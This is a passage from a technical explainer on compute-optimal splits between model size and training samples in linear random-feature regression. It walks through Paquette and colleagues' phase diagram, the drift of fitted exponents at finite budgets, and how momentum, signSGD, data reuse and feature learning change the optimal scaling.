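| Cross (only if b is above a + 1) | C^(-(1-1/a)) M^(-1/a) | falls |
| Model-size | M^(-min(b-1, a)) | falls |

Each of the four terms is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Their sum is at most four times the largest term, so Paquette and colleagues replace the sum with the largest term, which changes the constants but not the exponents. The largest term follows a bent line whose lowest point is where a falling line crosses a rising one, so setting those two terms equal gives the best split.

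The pair consists of the larger rising term and the larger falling term. The larger rising term is gradient noise if b is above 2a, and the training-time term otherwise. The larger falling term is the cross term if b is above a + 1 and the model has not yet trained on about M^a samples, and the model-size term otherwise. Since a + 1 is smaller than 2a whenever a is above 1, these two thresholds divide the values of b into three regimes.

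### Three regimes when a is above 1

If b is below a + 1 (Phase Ia), the best split balances the training-time term against the model-size term. This is the basic split from before, with M ~ C^(1/(a+1)), N ~ C^(a/(a+1)) and an excess loss that falls as C^(-(b-1)/(a+1)).

If b is between a + 1 and 2a (Phase II), the training-time term meets the cross term:

N^(-(b-1)/a) = M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)).

Dividing both sides by the power of N on the right leaves N^(-(b-a)/a) = M^(-1), so M = N^((b-a)/a). The budget MN is then N^(b/a), which gives

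M ~ C^(1-a/b), N ~ C^(a/b), excess loss ~ C^(-(b-1)/b).

If b is above 2a (Phase III), gradient noise meets the cross term:

N^(-(2-1/a)) = M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)).

Everything cancels except N^(-1) = M^(-1), so M and N grow in equal proportion:

M ~ C^(1/2), N ~ C^(1/2), excess loss ~ C^(-(1-1/(2a))).

The formulas for neighboring regimes agree at the borders. At b = a + 1, the exponent of M is 1/(a+1) and the loss exponent is a/(a+1). At b = 2a, the exponent of M is 1/2 and the loss exponent is 1 - 1/(2a). The exponent of M is at most 1/2 in all three regimes, so N grows at least as fast as M.

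The table follows one spectrum, a = 1.4, through all three. The borders are at b = 2.4 and b = 2.8.

| | b = 2 | b = 2.6 | b = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Ia | II | III |
| Exponent of M | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Exponent of N | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Exponent of the excess loss | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Growth in M for 1,000 times the budget | 18 | 24 | 32 |
| Growth in N for 1,000 times the budget | 56 | 41 | 32 |
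| Factor by which the excess loss falls | 18 | 70 | 85 |
| Samples for a million parameters | 250 million | 10 million | 1 million |

The last row, which leaves out constants, gives the best number of samples for a model with a million parameters. This number differs by a factor of 250 between the regimes in the first and last columns.

When the signal fades faster, the best split shifts towards parameters because there is less left to learn in the weak directions. With b = 3.8, the best million-parameter model learns only the first 19,000 or so directions. Its other features still help because the weight errors caused by the random projection shrink as M grows. With b = 2, the model needs to learn roughly a million directions, and learning the weakest of them takes 250 million samples.

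When b is above 2a, faster decay of the signal no longer changes either exponent. Noise from SGD's early steps is then the limiting factor, and its size depends on the spectrum.

Statisticians had also divided targets into three classes of difficulty, using the ratio (b-1)/a, which corresponds to the source condition. Paquette and colleagues say in an appendix that these classes are precisely their three phases, but only one of the two borders matches. The lower classical border, where the ratio is 1, is at b = a + 1, which is also the border between Phases Ia and II. The upper one, where the ratio is 2, is at b = 2a + 1, which is not the border between Phases II and III. For example, a target with a = 1.4 and b = 3.5 is in Phase III but in the middle class of the older scheme.

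### Why training through the cross-term stage never pays

In Phases II and III, a single model's loss falls quickly at first, then slowly while the cross term dominates, and levels off at the model-size term after about M^a samples. Under the best split, training stops at the start of the slow stage, when more samples could still lower the loss a great deal.

During the slow stage, the loss is proportional to M^(-1) N^(-(1-1/a)). With a = 1.4, doubling the samples cuts the loss by 18%, while doubling the parameters halves it for the same compute. Because 1-1/a is below 1 for every a, adding parameters is always the better use of compute. Paquette and colleagues find that training through this part of the curve is never optimal in any of their phases.

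A developer who trains every model until its loss levels off uses N ~ M^a, as in Phase Ia, and the excess loss falls as C^(-a/(a+1)). For a = 1.4 this is C^(-0.58), while the best split gives C^(-0.62) for b = 2.6 and C^(-0.64) for b = 3.8. At a budget of a billion, ignoring constants, the fully trained model has about twice the excess loss of the best one when b = 2.6, and 3.4 times when b = 3.8.

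So a loss curve that is still falling does not show that a model needs more data. With b = 2.6, a model with a million parameters would keep improving up to about 250 million samples, but under the best split it is trained on only 10 million.

### Spectra with a below 1

When a is below 1, the largest stable learning rate shrinks as M^(-(1-a)), so learning the first k directions takes about

N = k^a M^(1-a)

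samples. The cross term never exceeds the model-size term by more than a constant factor here, which leaves three terms. It is easiest to write them using k:

- the training-time term is k^(-(b-1))
- the gradient noise is M^(-(1-a)) k^(-(2a-1))
- the model-size term is M^(-min(b-1, a))

**Phase Ib (b below a + 1).** The training-time term equals the model-size term when k = M, as in Phase Ia. Since reaching direction M takes only about M samples here, the best split is M ~ C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(-(b-1)/2).

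**Phase IVa (b above a + 1, a between 0.586 and 1).** Gradient noise matches the model-size term, now M^(-a), also at k = M. So again N ~ M and M ~ C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(-a/2).

**Phase IVb (b above a + 1, a between 0.5 and 0.586).** The training-time term meets the gradient noise, when k = M^((1-a)/(b-2a)). Since b is above a + 1, this k is smaller than M. The number of samples is

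N ~ M^((1-a)(b-a)/(b-2a)),

and the exponent is below 1. For a = 0.55 and b = 2, it is 0.72, which gives M ~ C^0.58 and N ~ C^0.42. A budget 1,000 times larger calls for 55 times the parameters and 18 times the samples.

**Phase Ic (b above a + 1, a below 0.5).** The training-time term meets the model-size term M^(-a), when k = M^(a/(b-1)). This gives

N ~ M^(1-a+a²/(b-1)),

and the exponent is again below 1 whenever b is above a + 1. For a = 0.4 and b = 2, M grows as C^0.57.

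In Phases Ic and IVb, M grows faster than N, the reverse of the regimes with a above 1. Rewriting the exponents in Paquette and colleagues' table in terms of a and b shows that this holds at every point in both phases, though it is hard to see from the table as written.

In Phase Ic, the target lies mostly in the strong directions, and the random projection leaves an error of M^(-a) that training cannot remove. With a = 0.4 and b = 2, a model with a million parameters needs to learn only about 250 directions, using about 36,000 samples, before its training-time term falls to that level. Any further compute should go into more parameters, which reduce the projection error.

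In Phase IVb, the problem is noise, which falls as k^(-(2a-1)). This rate is almost flat when a is near 0.5, so longer training removes very little of the noise. A larger model has less noise because it needs a lower learning rate, and smaller steps make smaller errors. The reduction is large enough that enlarging the model is worthwhile even though it leaves less compute for samples.

The border at 0.586 comes from the same effect. Replacing N with C/M makes the gradient noise proportional to M raised to the power (4a - 2 - a²)/a. This power is zero at a = 2 - √2 ≈ 0.586. At a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has more noise when a is above this value and less when a is below it.

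These results have weaker support than those for a above 1, because the proofs do not extend below a = 1/2. Paquette and colleagues conjecture Phase Ic, and they expect, but have not proved, that Phase Ib continues below that value.

### Tuning the learning rate in Phase IV

These splits all assume the largest stable learning rate, which is the best choice in Phases I, II and III because every term that matters there shrinks as the rate rises. The batch size doesn't affect the exponents in any phase.

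Phase IV is different because a higher learning rate increases the gradient noise when a is below 1, as Kim, Song and Yun (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*. A higher rate also shrinks the training-time term, so an intermediate rate is best.

Paquette and colleagues find that this best rate falls faster with M than stability requires. At the optimum, the training-time term, the gradient noise and the model-size term are all equal, and the best split is

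M ~ C^((b-1)/(b-1+a(b-a))), excess loss ~ M^(-a).

One formula now covers all of Phase IV, so the distinction between IVa and IVb disappears. The table compares the exponents for one example from IVa and one from IVb.

| | Largest stable rate: M | Tuned rate: M | Largest stable rate: excess loss | Tuned rate: excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 2.2 (IVa) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
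| a = 0.55, b = 2 (IVb) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The gain is small in both examples, but the exponent of M is now above 1/2 throughout Phase IV, including the part where it was exactly 1/2 before.

### The phase diagram and the square-root rule

The next table collects the splits with the largest stable learning rate. The target must have b above 1 in every phase.

| Phase | a | b | Terms that meet | Exponent of M | Exponent of the excess loss |
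|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | above 1 | below a + 1 | Training-time, model-size | 1/(a+1) | (b-1)/(a+1) |
| II | above 1 | a + 1 to 2a | Training-time, cross | 1 - a/b | (b-1)/b |
| III | above 1 | above 2a | Gradient noise, cross | 1/2 | 1 - 1/(2a) |
| Ib | below 1 | below a + 1 | Training-time, model-size | 1/2 | (b-1)/2 |
| Ic | below 0.5 | above a + 1 | Training-time, model-size | (b-1)/((2-a)(b-1)+a²) | a times the exponent of M |
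| IVa | 0.586 to 1 | above a + 1 | Gradient noise, model-size | 1/2 | a/2 |
| IVb | 0.5 to 0.586 | above a + 1 | Training-time, gradient noise | (b-2a)/((2-a)(b-a)-a) | (1-a)(b-1)/((2-a)(b-a)-a) |

The loss exponent changes continuously across every border, and so does the exponent of M, except between IVa and IVb. For instance, at b = 2, the exponent of M jumps from 0.50 to 0.59 as a drops below 0.586. Five phases meet at a = 1, b = 2, where all the terms interact, and Paquette and colleagues leave the behavior there to future work.

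Phases Ib, III and IVa, which together fill a large part of the diagram, all have M ~ C^(1/2). Paquette and colleagues say this suggests "a potential universal scaling law" and leave it to future research. In their introduction they go further and say that it "verifies theoretically the Chinchilla scaling", the rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. This agreement does not settle whether the square-root rule explains language models.

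Even within the linear model, I would not infer much from areas in the diagram, since we have no reason to assume that real tasks are spread evenly over it. The image task measured earlier, for instance, is in Phase Ia, where M grows as C^(1/3). Phases Ib, III and IVa also reach the exponent 1/2 in different ways. In Phase Ib it comes from the shrinking learning rate, and in Phase III from two kinds of error that balance at N = M. In Phase IVa it holds only without tuning the learning rate.

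### Testing the splits in simulations

Paquette and colleagues tested these formulas on the linear model with a method that Hoffmann and colleagues had used on language models. They trained 13 model sizes, from 200 to 12,800 parameters, and fitted power laws to the lowest loss at each compute budget and to the size that achieved it. This is called an iso-compute fit because each comparison holds compute constant.

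They estimated the exponent of M in two ways. The first uses the trained size with the lowest loss at each budget. The second fits a parabola to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of M and uses the parabola's lowest point, which can lie between two trained sizes. They did not use Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, which fits a formula to all the losses at once.

Their main example lies on the border between Phases II and III. The predicted loss exponent is 0.643 for a = 1.4 and b = 2.8.

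| Quantity | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the excess loss | 0.648 | 0.643 |
| Exponent of M, best trained size | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Exponent of M, parabola | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The simulation is accurate enough to rule out the basic split, which would give 0.42 for M and 0.58 for the loss at this a. It is a good check on the four-term formula, especially because the derivation depends on an unproved step from random matrix theory. It doesn't test whether the formula holds for real networks, because the simulated model is the one the formula describes.

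Paquette and colleagues repeated the procedure for 32 pairs of a and b across the diagram. The loss exponents agreed with the theory quite well, and the exponents of M less well. The two ways of estimating M also disagreed in places. They attribute this partly to using the same range of budgets for every pair.

The fitted exponent depends heavily on the range of budgets. For a = 1 and b = 2.4, where the theory predicts M ~ C^0.5, a fit over budgets from 1 million to 100 million gave an exponent of 0.51. Narrowing the range to between 2 million and 50 million raised it to 0.58. The loss changes little near the best model size, which makes the loss exponent easier to measure but the best size harder to locate. Errors in the best size affect the fitted exponent more when the range of budgets is narrow.

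### Exponents that keep drifting

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because the exponents in the phase table describe the limit of infinite budget. At any finite budget, lower-order terms still contribute, so the slope of the compute-optimal frontier changes as the budget grows.

Paquette and colleagues separated this effect from measurement error by solving their equation for the loss directly, without running SGD. This avoided random fluctuations and let them use a fine grid of model sizes, each 5% larger than the last. For one example, they slid a small window of budgets from about 20,000 operations up to 20 million and fitted the exponents in each window. The exponent of M rose from 0.450 to 0.575, and the loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413. A single fit over the whole range gave 0.52 and 0.42, close to the averages over the windows, and looks like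 a clean power law even though the exponent of M changed throughout the range.

The exponents are still changing at model sizes that can be reached with one day of computing on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. This drift appears in the SGD runs, the exact equation and the four-term formula, so it can't be an artifact of noisy training. The paper calls it a potential warning for scaling laws derived from experiments.

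This rough calculation uses a = 1.4, b = 3.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, which is in Phase III. At small budgets, gradient noise has not yet overtaken the training-time term, so the best split scales as if it balanced the training-time term against the cross term. The formula for that balance, used outside its range, gives M ~ C^0.63. The table shows the best split and the local exponents, which are the slopes at each budget. It uses the same constants as the earlier table of the four terms, including the uncertain one for gradient noise, so the budgets are approximate. I left out the model-size term, which is smaller and changes the exponents by at most about 0.01.

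| Budget | Best M | Best N | Local exponent of M | Local exponent of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 490 | 200 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 10^7 | 6,500 | 1,500 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 10^9 | 71,000 | 14,000 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 10^11 | 730,000 | 137,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

If a developer measures the slopes around a budget of 10^5 and extrapolates to 10^11, the resulting model has 1.5 million parameters, about twice the best size. Its excess loss is 30% higher than it needs to be. Extending the loss slope of 0.69 to the larger budget also predicts an excess loss 37% lower than the best model achieves.

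At the largest budget, the best model has about five times as many parameters as samples, although both grow at the same rate.

The drift is worst near the border between Phases IVa and IVb. At a = 0.6 and b = 2, just on the IVa side, the best split has M ~ C^0.50 and an excess loss of C^(-0.300). The corner that is optimal on the IVb side would have M ~ C^0.59 and an excess loss of C^(-0.294). At a budget of 10^12, ignoring constants, the two models differ by a factor of 12 in size but by only 18% in loss. Ordinary constant factors can easily determine which is better unless the budget is enormous. Paquette and colleagues plot the measured exponents in this region for model sizes up to 10^24, and they say that Phase IV needs larger models than they could simulate to match the theory quantitatively.

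The errors are smaller away from such borders. Paquette and colleagues think that more than 1,000 parameters are enough in all phases if an error of 0.05 in the exponents is tolerable. If the budget grows 1,000-fold, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of M changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.4.

Finite size can also change the slope of the compute-optimal frontier in neural networks. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) derives a compute-optimal law for networks learning a target made of many parts, each learned fairly suddenly. For one such target, the theory predicts that loss is proportional to the compute budget to the power -1/3. The simulated slope was slightly steeper because the theory sums over infinitely many parts, while the simulation includes only finitely many.

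Anyone fitting a scaling law over a limited range can check it by fitting the lower and upper halves separately. If the two exponents differ, the fitted law is an average over that range, and its predictions for larger budgets will be inaccurate.

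## Other optimizers and repeated data

All the splits so far assume training with plain SGD that uses each sample once. They depend on a because SGD needs about i^a samples to learn direction i. That number depends partly on the data, since inputs vary so little along the weak directions, and partly on SGD itself. Another method might learn the same direction in fewer steps, or take several steps on each sample.

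The best split depends partly on the training algorithm. Some kinds of momentum shift it, usually towards more parameters. Sign-based updates, a simplified form of the Adam optimizer, shift it only for some values of a and b. Reusing data doesn't change the best model size but can greatly reduce the number of distinct samples needed.

### Why ordinary momentum changes nothing

An optimizer with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, called the velocity, and moves the parameters along it as well as along the current gradient. Each step first multiplies the velocity by a fixed factor, usually 0.9, so a gradient has little influence after a few dozen steps.

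Ferbach and colleagues show that SGD with a constant momentum factor follows the same loss law as plain SGD with a higher learning rate. If γ is the rate for the current gradient, γ' the rate for the velocity and δ the share of the velocity lost per step, the equivalent SGD rate is γ + γ'/δ. With a momentum factor of 0.9, δ is 0.1, so the velocity adds 10γ' to the rate. Every exponent stays the same, including those of the best split between model size and samples.

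In a weak direction, the true gradient hardly changes even over a thousand steps. A velocity with a short memory therefore points in about the same direction as the average recent gradient, and has no benefit beyond that of a higher learning rate.

### Momentum with a growing memory

Ferbach and colleagues instead propose dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), named after Yurii Nesterov's classical momentum method. At step t, the velocity shrinks by only a fraction δ/(1+t), so it always reflects gradients from a fixed fraction of the run so far.

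While the remaining error in direction i is still about the whole weight w_i, each gradient is proportional to λ_i w_i, and after t steps the velocity is the sum of about t gradients. Moving at this velocity for t steps changes the weight by about γ' t² λ_i w_i. Plain SGD changes it by about γ t λ_i w_i, so the speed-up comes from having t² in place of t.

The velocity also accumulates noise from t gradients, which limits γ'. If γ' stays constant during training, its largest stable value is about 1/M. This version, DANA-constant, is no better than SGD until N exceeds M, because the velocity has too little effect before then.

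The better version, DANA-decaying, uses the fact that only some of the M directions matter early in training. After t steps, about t^(1/a) directions have an eigenvalue above 1/t. Replacing M with this number gives γ' ~ t^(-1/a), which starts high and falls as more directions come into play. Direction i is then learned once

t^(2-1/a) λ_i ~ 1.

N^(2-1/a) therefore replaces N wherever N appears in the loss. With a = 2, SGD learns about 1,000 directions from a million samples and DANA-decaying learns about 32,000, ignoring constants. The model-size term doesn't change, because it describes what the features can represent.

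### The split under DANA

For b below a + 1, the best split still balances the model-size term against the training-time term, and still does so when training has just reached direction M. For SGD this takes M^a samples. For DANA-decaying, it happens when N^(2-1/a) = M^a, which gives

N ~ M^(a²/(2a-1)).

Putting this into C = MN gives

M ~ C^((2a-1)/(a²+2a-1)), excess loss ~ C^(-(b-1)(2a-1)/(a²+2a-1)).

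This agrees with the compute-optimal exponents that Ferbach and colleagues list, with a/2 in place of their α. A step of DANA takes a constant factor more compute than a step of SGD, so the budget is still proportional to M times N.

| Spectral exponent a | Exponent of M, SGD | Exponent of M, DANA-decaying | Samples for a million parameters, SGD | Samples for a million parameters, DANA-decaying |
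|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 4 million | 1.1 million |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1 billion | 5.6 million |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1 trillion | 100 million |

The last two columns leave out constants. The gain is largest for steep spectra, where SGD is slowest, and vanishes as a approaches 1. N still grows faster than M for every a above 1, since a² is larger than 2a - 1. The split still doesn't depend on b.

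For b above a + 1, DANA can reverse the earlier conclusion that training through the cross-term stage is never worthwhile. Under DANA-decaying, the cross term falls as N^(-(2-1/a)(1-1/a)) with samples and as M^(-1) with model size. When a is above about 2.62, it falls faster with N than with M, so extra compute is better used on samples, and the best run continues until the loss reaches the model-size term.

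With a = 3 and b = 7, for example, the best split has M ~ C^0.50 for SGD and M ~ C^0.36 for DANA. DANA's best split therefore uses more data, and its excess loss falls as C^(-1.07) instead of C^(-0.83). With a = 1.4 and b = 3.8, DANA's best split uses a larger model than SGD's, with M ~ C^0.56 instead of C^0.50.

Ferbach and colleagues conclude that DANA-decaying never has its best split at M ~ C^(1/2) when a is above 1, but their formulas allow one exception when a is between 1 and 2.62. As b goes from a + 1 to 2a, the exponent of M rises from below 1/2 to above it, and it equals 1/2 at b = a + a²/(2a-1). Still, the square-root rule does not hold across a whole region of the phase diagram for DANA-decaying, whereas it does for SGD.

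For a below 1, DANA gives the same exponents as SGD, and whether any momentum method can do better there is an open question.

The proofs have some gaps. They rely on the deterministic equivalent and drop small terms from the equations of training. For DANA-decaying, the theorem covers velocity rates that fall as t^(-κ) with κ strictly between 1/a and 1. This excludes the best value, κ = 1/a, where Ferbach and colleagues rely partly on heuristics. Their simulations support the theory, though. Across 84 pairs of a and b and model sizes from 200 to 12,800, the measured loss exponents were within 0.09 of the theory and the exponents of M within about 0.13.

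### Momentum on text

Ferbach and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older neural network that reads text one token at a time, on web text. The value of a is unknown for these networks, so they tried many values of κ. In the linear model, a velocity rate of t^(-κ) replaces N with N^(2-κ) as long as training is stable. The model therefore predicts that training diverges when κ is small, beats SGD at intermediate values, and does no better than SGD at κ = 1.

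The LSTMs behaved this way, with training diverging for κ below 0.6 and the loss falling faster with compute than under SGD for κ from 0.6 to 0.9. At κ = 1 and above, the exponent matched SGD's. The best exponent came at κ = 0.7, which would correspond to a ≈ 1.4 in the linear model, but Ferbach and colleagues caution that the meaning of a is unclear for LSTMs. Ordinary momentum with factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 gave nearly the same loss curves as SGD at matching effective learning rates, except at the start of training.

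The qualitative match is impressive, since these networks are nonlinear and train on cross-entropy. But the improvement in the exponent was small, and it was measured only on the smaller models, because the power law broke down on the largest ones. Only loss exponents are reported for the LSTMs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the best split changes.

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, built the same idea into AdamW and trained transformer language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. To reach the same loss, a tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the new optimizer. The advantage held or grew with model size, which suggests a better exponent, since a better constant alone would give the same advantage at every size. Removing the damping made training unstable, as the linear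 model predicts.

Every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, so this experiment could not have detected whether the new optimizer changes the best split. If it does, the experiment may also understate the optimizer's gain.

### Signs instead of gradients

SignSGD looks only at the sign of each entry of the gradient, and moves every parameter by the same amount γ in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues study it because Adam, which divides each entry by its typical recent size, is harder to analyse. They use the same random features and exact targets as Paquette and colleagues. For a above 1 and b below 2a + 1, their loss formula is

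M^(-min(b-1, a)) + (M^(1/2) γN)^(-2(b-1)/(2a-b+1)) + M^(-(3a-1)/(a+1)) (γN)^(-2(a-1)/(a+1)) + γ²M.

These are the model-size term, the training-time term, the cross term and the noise. The model-size term is the same as for SGD.

With signSGD, the training-time and cross terms fall faster with N than they do with SGD. SGD's steps get smaller as the prediction error shrinks, but signSGD's steps stay the same size, so they get larger relative to the remaining error. In the linear model, signSGD acts like SGD with a learning rate of about γ√M / √L, where L is the current loss, so progress speeds up as the loss falls.

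Because the steps never shrink, the noise stays at or above γ²M however long training runs, even though the targets are exact. With γ fixed, a larger budget would bring no benefit, so γ has to fall as the model grows.

For b below a + 1, the best γ puts the noise level with the model-size term:

γ²M = M^(-(b-1)), so γ = M^(-b/2).

The training-time term reaches the same level when

M^(1/2) γN = M^((2a-b+1)/2).

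After substituting γ, the b's cancel and N = M^a, the same split as for SGD, with the same loss exponent. This is because the effective rate γ√M / √L reaches SGD's constant stability limit just as the loss falls to the noise floor, and is lower during the rest of the run. SignSGD therefore never learns the weak directions faster than SGD does at its highest stable rate.

### Where signSGD is better than SGD

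The two methods also agree for b between a + 1 and 2a, where the split is M ~ C^(1-a/b). Above 2a, SGD is limited by the noise from its large early steps. SignSGD's early steps are no larger than its late ones, so it avoids this bottleneck and keeps the same split up to b = 2a + 1. Beyond that, the exponent of M stays at (a+1)/(2a+1).

The table compares the exponents for a = 1.4, the spectrum used earlier for SGD's phases.

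| | b = 2 | b = 2.6 | b = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of M, SGD | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Exponent of M, signSGD | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Exponent of M, DANA-decaying | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Exponent of the excess loss, SGD | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Exponent of the excess loss, signSGD | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Exponent of the excess loss, DANA-decaying | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

For b = 3.8, the optimal model size M grows faster than the sample count N under both alternatives to SGD. If the compute budget grows 1,000-fold, the best split uses 79 times as many parameters and 13 times as many samples with signSGD, and 32 times as many of each with SGD.

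SignSGD also has a better loss exponent than SGD in most of the region where a is below 1 and b is above a + 1, where gradient noise also limits SGD. The exception is a region where a is between 0.5 and 2/3 and b is large. With a = 0.8 and b = 2.2, SGD at its best learning rate has a loss exponent of 0.41 and an exponent of M of 0.52, while SignSGD has 0.46 and 0.58.

These results use a constant learning rate. Because signSGD's noise doesn't shrink on its own, a decaying schedule can improve its loss exponent even for small b and exact targets, where decay doesn't help SGD. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, Kim and colleagues' upper bound on the loss falls as C^(-0.19) with a decaying schedule and C^(-0.17) with a constant rate.

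Adam may help more in real networks than in the linear model. In the linear model, every feature is a random mixture of the same inputs, so no parameter has systematically larger gradients than another, and Adam's separate step size for each parameter does little beyond adjusting the overall scale. In a real network, gradients can differ greatly in size between layers, or between common and rare words.

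Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same loss formula as signSGD when it averages squared gradients over a long enough period. They support this with a heuristic calculation but have no proof. In simulations, the exponents of the loss and the best model size matched signSGD's. In one simulated example, Ferbach and colleagues found that Adam with cosine decay scaled like SGD, which the conjecture allows for many values of b up to 2a. If the conjecture is right, replacing SGD with Adam would leave the basic split between model size and samples unchanged, apart from the effect of schedules.

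### Using the same samples again

One-pass training ties the number of steps to the number of samples. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, separate the two. They take L steps of SGD on N samples, and each step picks one of the N samples at random. The compute budget is then

C = M × L.

The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, random features and label noise with a variance of 1. The learning rate starts at a value γ of at most about 1/log N and halves at regular intervals, as in the earlier one-pass theorem. For b at most a, they prove that the excess loss is

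M^(-(b-1)) + (γL')^(-(b-1)/a),

up to constant factors, where L' = L/log L. The result holds with the same high probability as the one-pass theorem, and only as long as L' is at most N^(a/b)/γ.

This is the one-pass formula with the number of steps in place of the number of samples, so up to the limit, a repeated sample is as good as a new one. This fits experiments on language models, in which training on the same text up to four times worked about as well as training on new text.

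Label noise limits how much extra passes help. Ignoring logarithms, the model learns the first k = L^(1/a) directions in L steps, and the noise adds about k/N to the loss, as it does in one pass. This stays below the training-time term, k^(-(b-1)), as long as k^b < N, which is equivalent to L < N^(a/b). Beyond that, extra passes mostly fit the noise.

The best split of the compute budget is therefore

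M ~ C^(1/(a+1)), L ~ C^(a/(a+1)).

The exponents of M and of the excess loss are the same as for one-pass SGD, but the number of distinct samples no longer has to equal L. Training has to reach direction M, so it needs only

N ~ M^b ~ C^(b/(a+1)).

The next table uses a = 2 and b = 1.5 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Budget | Parameters M | Steps L | Distinct samples N | Passes over the data |
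|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 1 million | 32,000 | 32 |
| 10^12 | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |

At the largest budget, one-pass SGD would need 100 times as much data for the same loss. The reduction in data is a factor of M^(a-b), so it disappears when b = a. Here b determines how much data a developer must collect, although it had no effect on the basic one-pass split.

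Reusing data helps most when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. With a billion samples and the same exponents, the best one-pass model has about 32,000 parameters and an excess loss of about 0.0056. A model with a million parameters trained for 1,000 passes reaches about 0.001, but takes about 30,000 times as much compute. Beyond that, neither more compute nor a larger model helps much.

In simulations with a = 2, b = 1.5 and 1,000 parameters, the excess loss fell as N grew, with exponents close to the predicted 0.33 with reuse and 0.25 without. These runs went through the samples in order on each pass, as developers usually do, instead of picking them at random. This suggests that the result does not depend on the random picking assumed in the theorem.

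When b is between a and a + 1, reusing data doesn't improve the exponents. One-pass SGD with a well-chosen learning rate already reaches N^(-(b-1)/b), the same rate that reuse achieves for smaller b. Label noise limits the rate in this range, so extra steps cannot help.

The same noise limits how much momentum can help. Ferbach and colleagues use exact targets, which is why a million-parameter model with a = 1.5 could be trained on only 5.6 million samples. With label noise, no optimizer can estimate M directions well enough from fewer than about M^b samples. For a million parameters and b = 1.4, that is about 250 million, so DANA could cut SGD's billion samples by at most a factor of four, compared with nearly 200 when the targets are exact. Lin, Wu and Bartlett leave combining data reuse with momentum or Adam to future work.

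## When the features are learned

Every split so far assumes that the model's features stay as they were at the start of training. Experiments on CIFAR-5M, a set of about six million small generated images, showed the limits of that assumption. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues used this data to train the linearized ResNet whose excess loss matched the prediction. They also trained the ordinary, nonlinear version at several widths, for 64 passes over the data, and its loss fell considerably faster with compute. Its neural tangent kernel kept changing throughout training, so the values a ≈ 2 and b ≈ 1.15, measured at the start, no longer described the network.

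### A linear network that can change its features

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan built a model with changing features that is still simple enough to solve. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues keep the M random features z of the linear model but add a second trainable layer. The prediction is

v · (Q z),

where v is the usual list of M parameters and Q is an M × M matrix that starts as the identity. SGD trains both v and Q. A constant g sets how fast Q changes, and g = 0 gives back the fixed-feature model.

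Q can only recombine the M features, so training makes some functions easier to learn but never changes which functions the model can represent. If SGD could also change the random projection, a model with a single feature could fit the whole target, and model size would not matter.

Q has M² entries, so M is no longer the number of trained parameters. Bordelon and colleagues still count compute as M × N, because the M features stand for the parameters of a real network. Counting every entry of Q would give a different split of the compute budget.

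### Why training speeds up

A step on Q changes the prediction in proportion to |v|², the squared length of v. As v grows, SGD learns every direction faster, as if the learning rate were increasing.

How far v grows depends on the target. The two layers of a linear network grow together, so |v|² becomes proportional to the length of the combined weight vector, which is the kernel norm of what the model has learned so far. If b is above a + 1, that norm stays finite, so v stops growing and the speed-up is only a constant factor. If b is below a + 1, the squared norm grows as k^(a+1-b) with the number k of directions learned, and the speed-up grows as k^((a+1-b)/2).

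With fixed features, learning direction k takes about k^a samples. Dividing by the speed-up gives

k^a / k^((a+1-b)/2) = k^((a+b-1)/2).

With a = 2 and b = 1.5, SGD learns direction 1,000 after about 5,600 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants. Since the loss beyond direction k is k^(-(b-1)), the training-time term becomes

N^(-2(b-1)/(a+b-1))

instead of N^(-(b-1)/a). The new exponent is always larger for b below a + 1, and nearly twice as large when b is close to 1.

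Bordelon and colleagues reach the same exponent by successive approximation. They start from the fixed-feature loss curve, calculate how fast the features would change along it, use that to recalculate the loss curve, and repeat. For a = b = 2, the exponent starts at 0.50, moves to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.69, and settles at 0.67. In their simulations of linear networks without the frozen projection, |v|² levelled off for b above a + 1 and kept growing at the predicted rate for b below it.

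With a small g, the loss follows the fixed-feature curve before it starts to fall faster. This first phase is long when b is close to a + 1. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and g = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a length of about 10 million steps.

### The split with learned features

The best split still has training just reaching direction M, because the model-size term stays at M^(-(b-1)). Reaching that direction now takes

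N ~ M^((a+b-1)/2)

samples. Putting this into C = MN gives

M ~ C^(2/(a+b+1)), N ~ C^((a+b-1)/(a+b+1)), excess loss ~ C^(-2(b-1)/(a+b+1)).

The loss exponent matches the one Bordelon and colleagues list, after allowing for differences in notation. The loss in their simulations of the model fell as predicted. For b above a + 1, the splits are the same as with fixed features.

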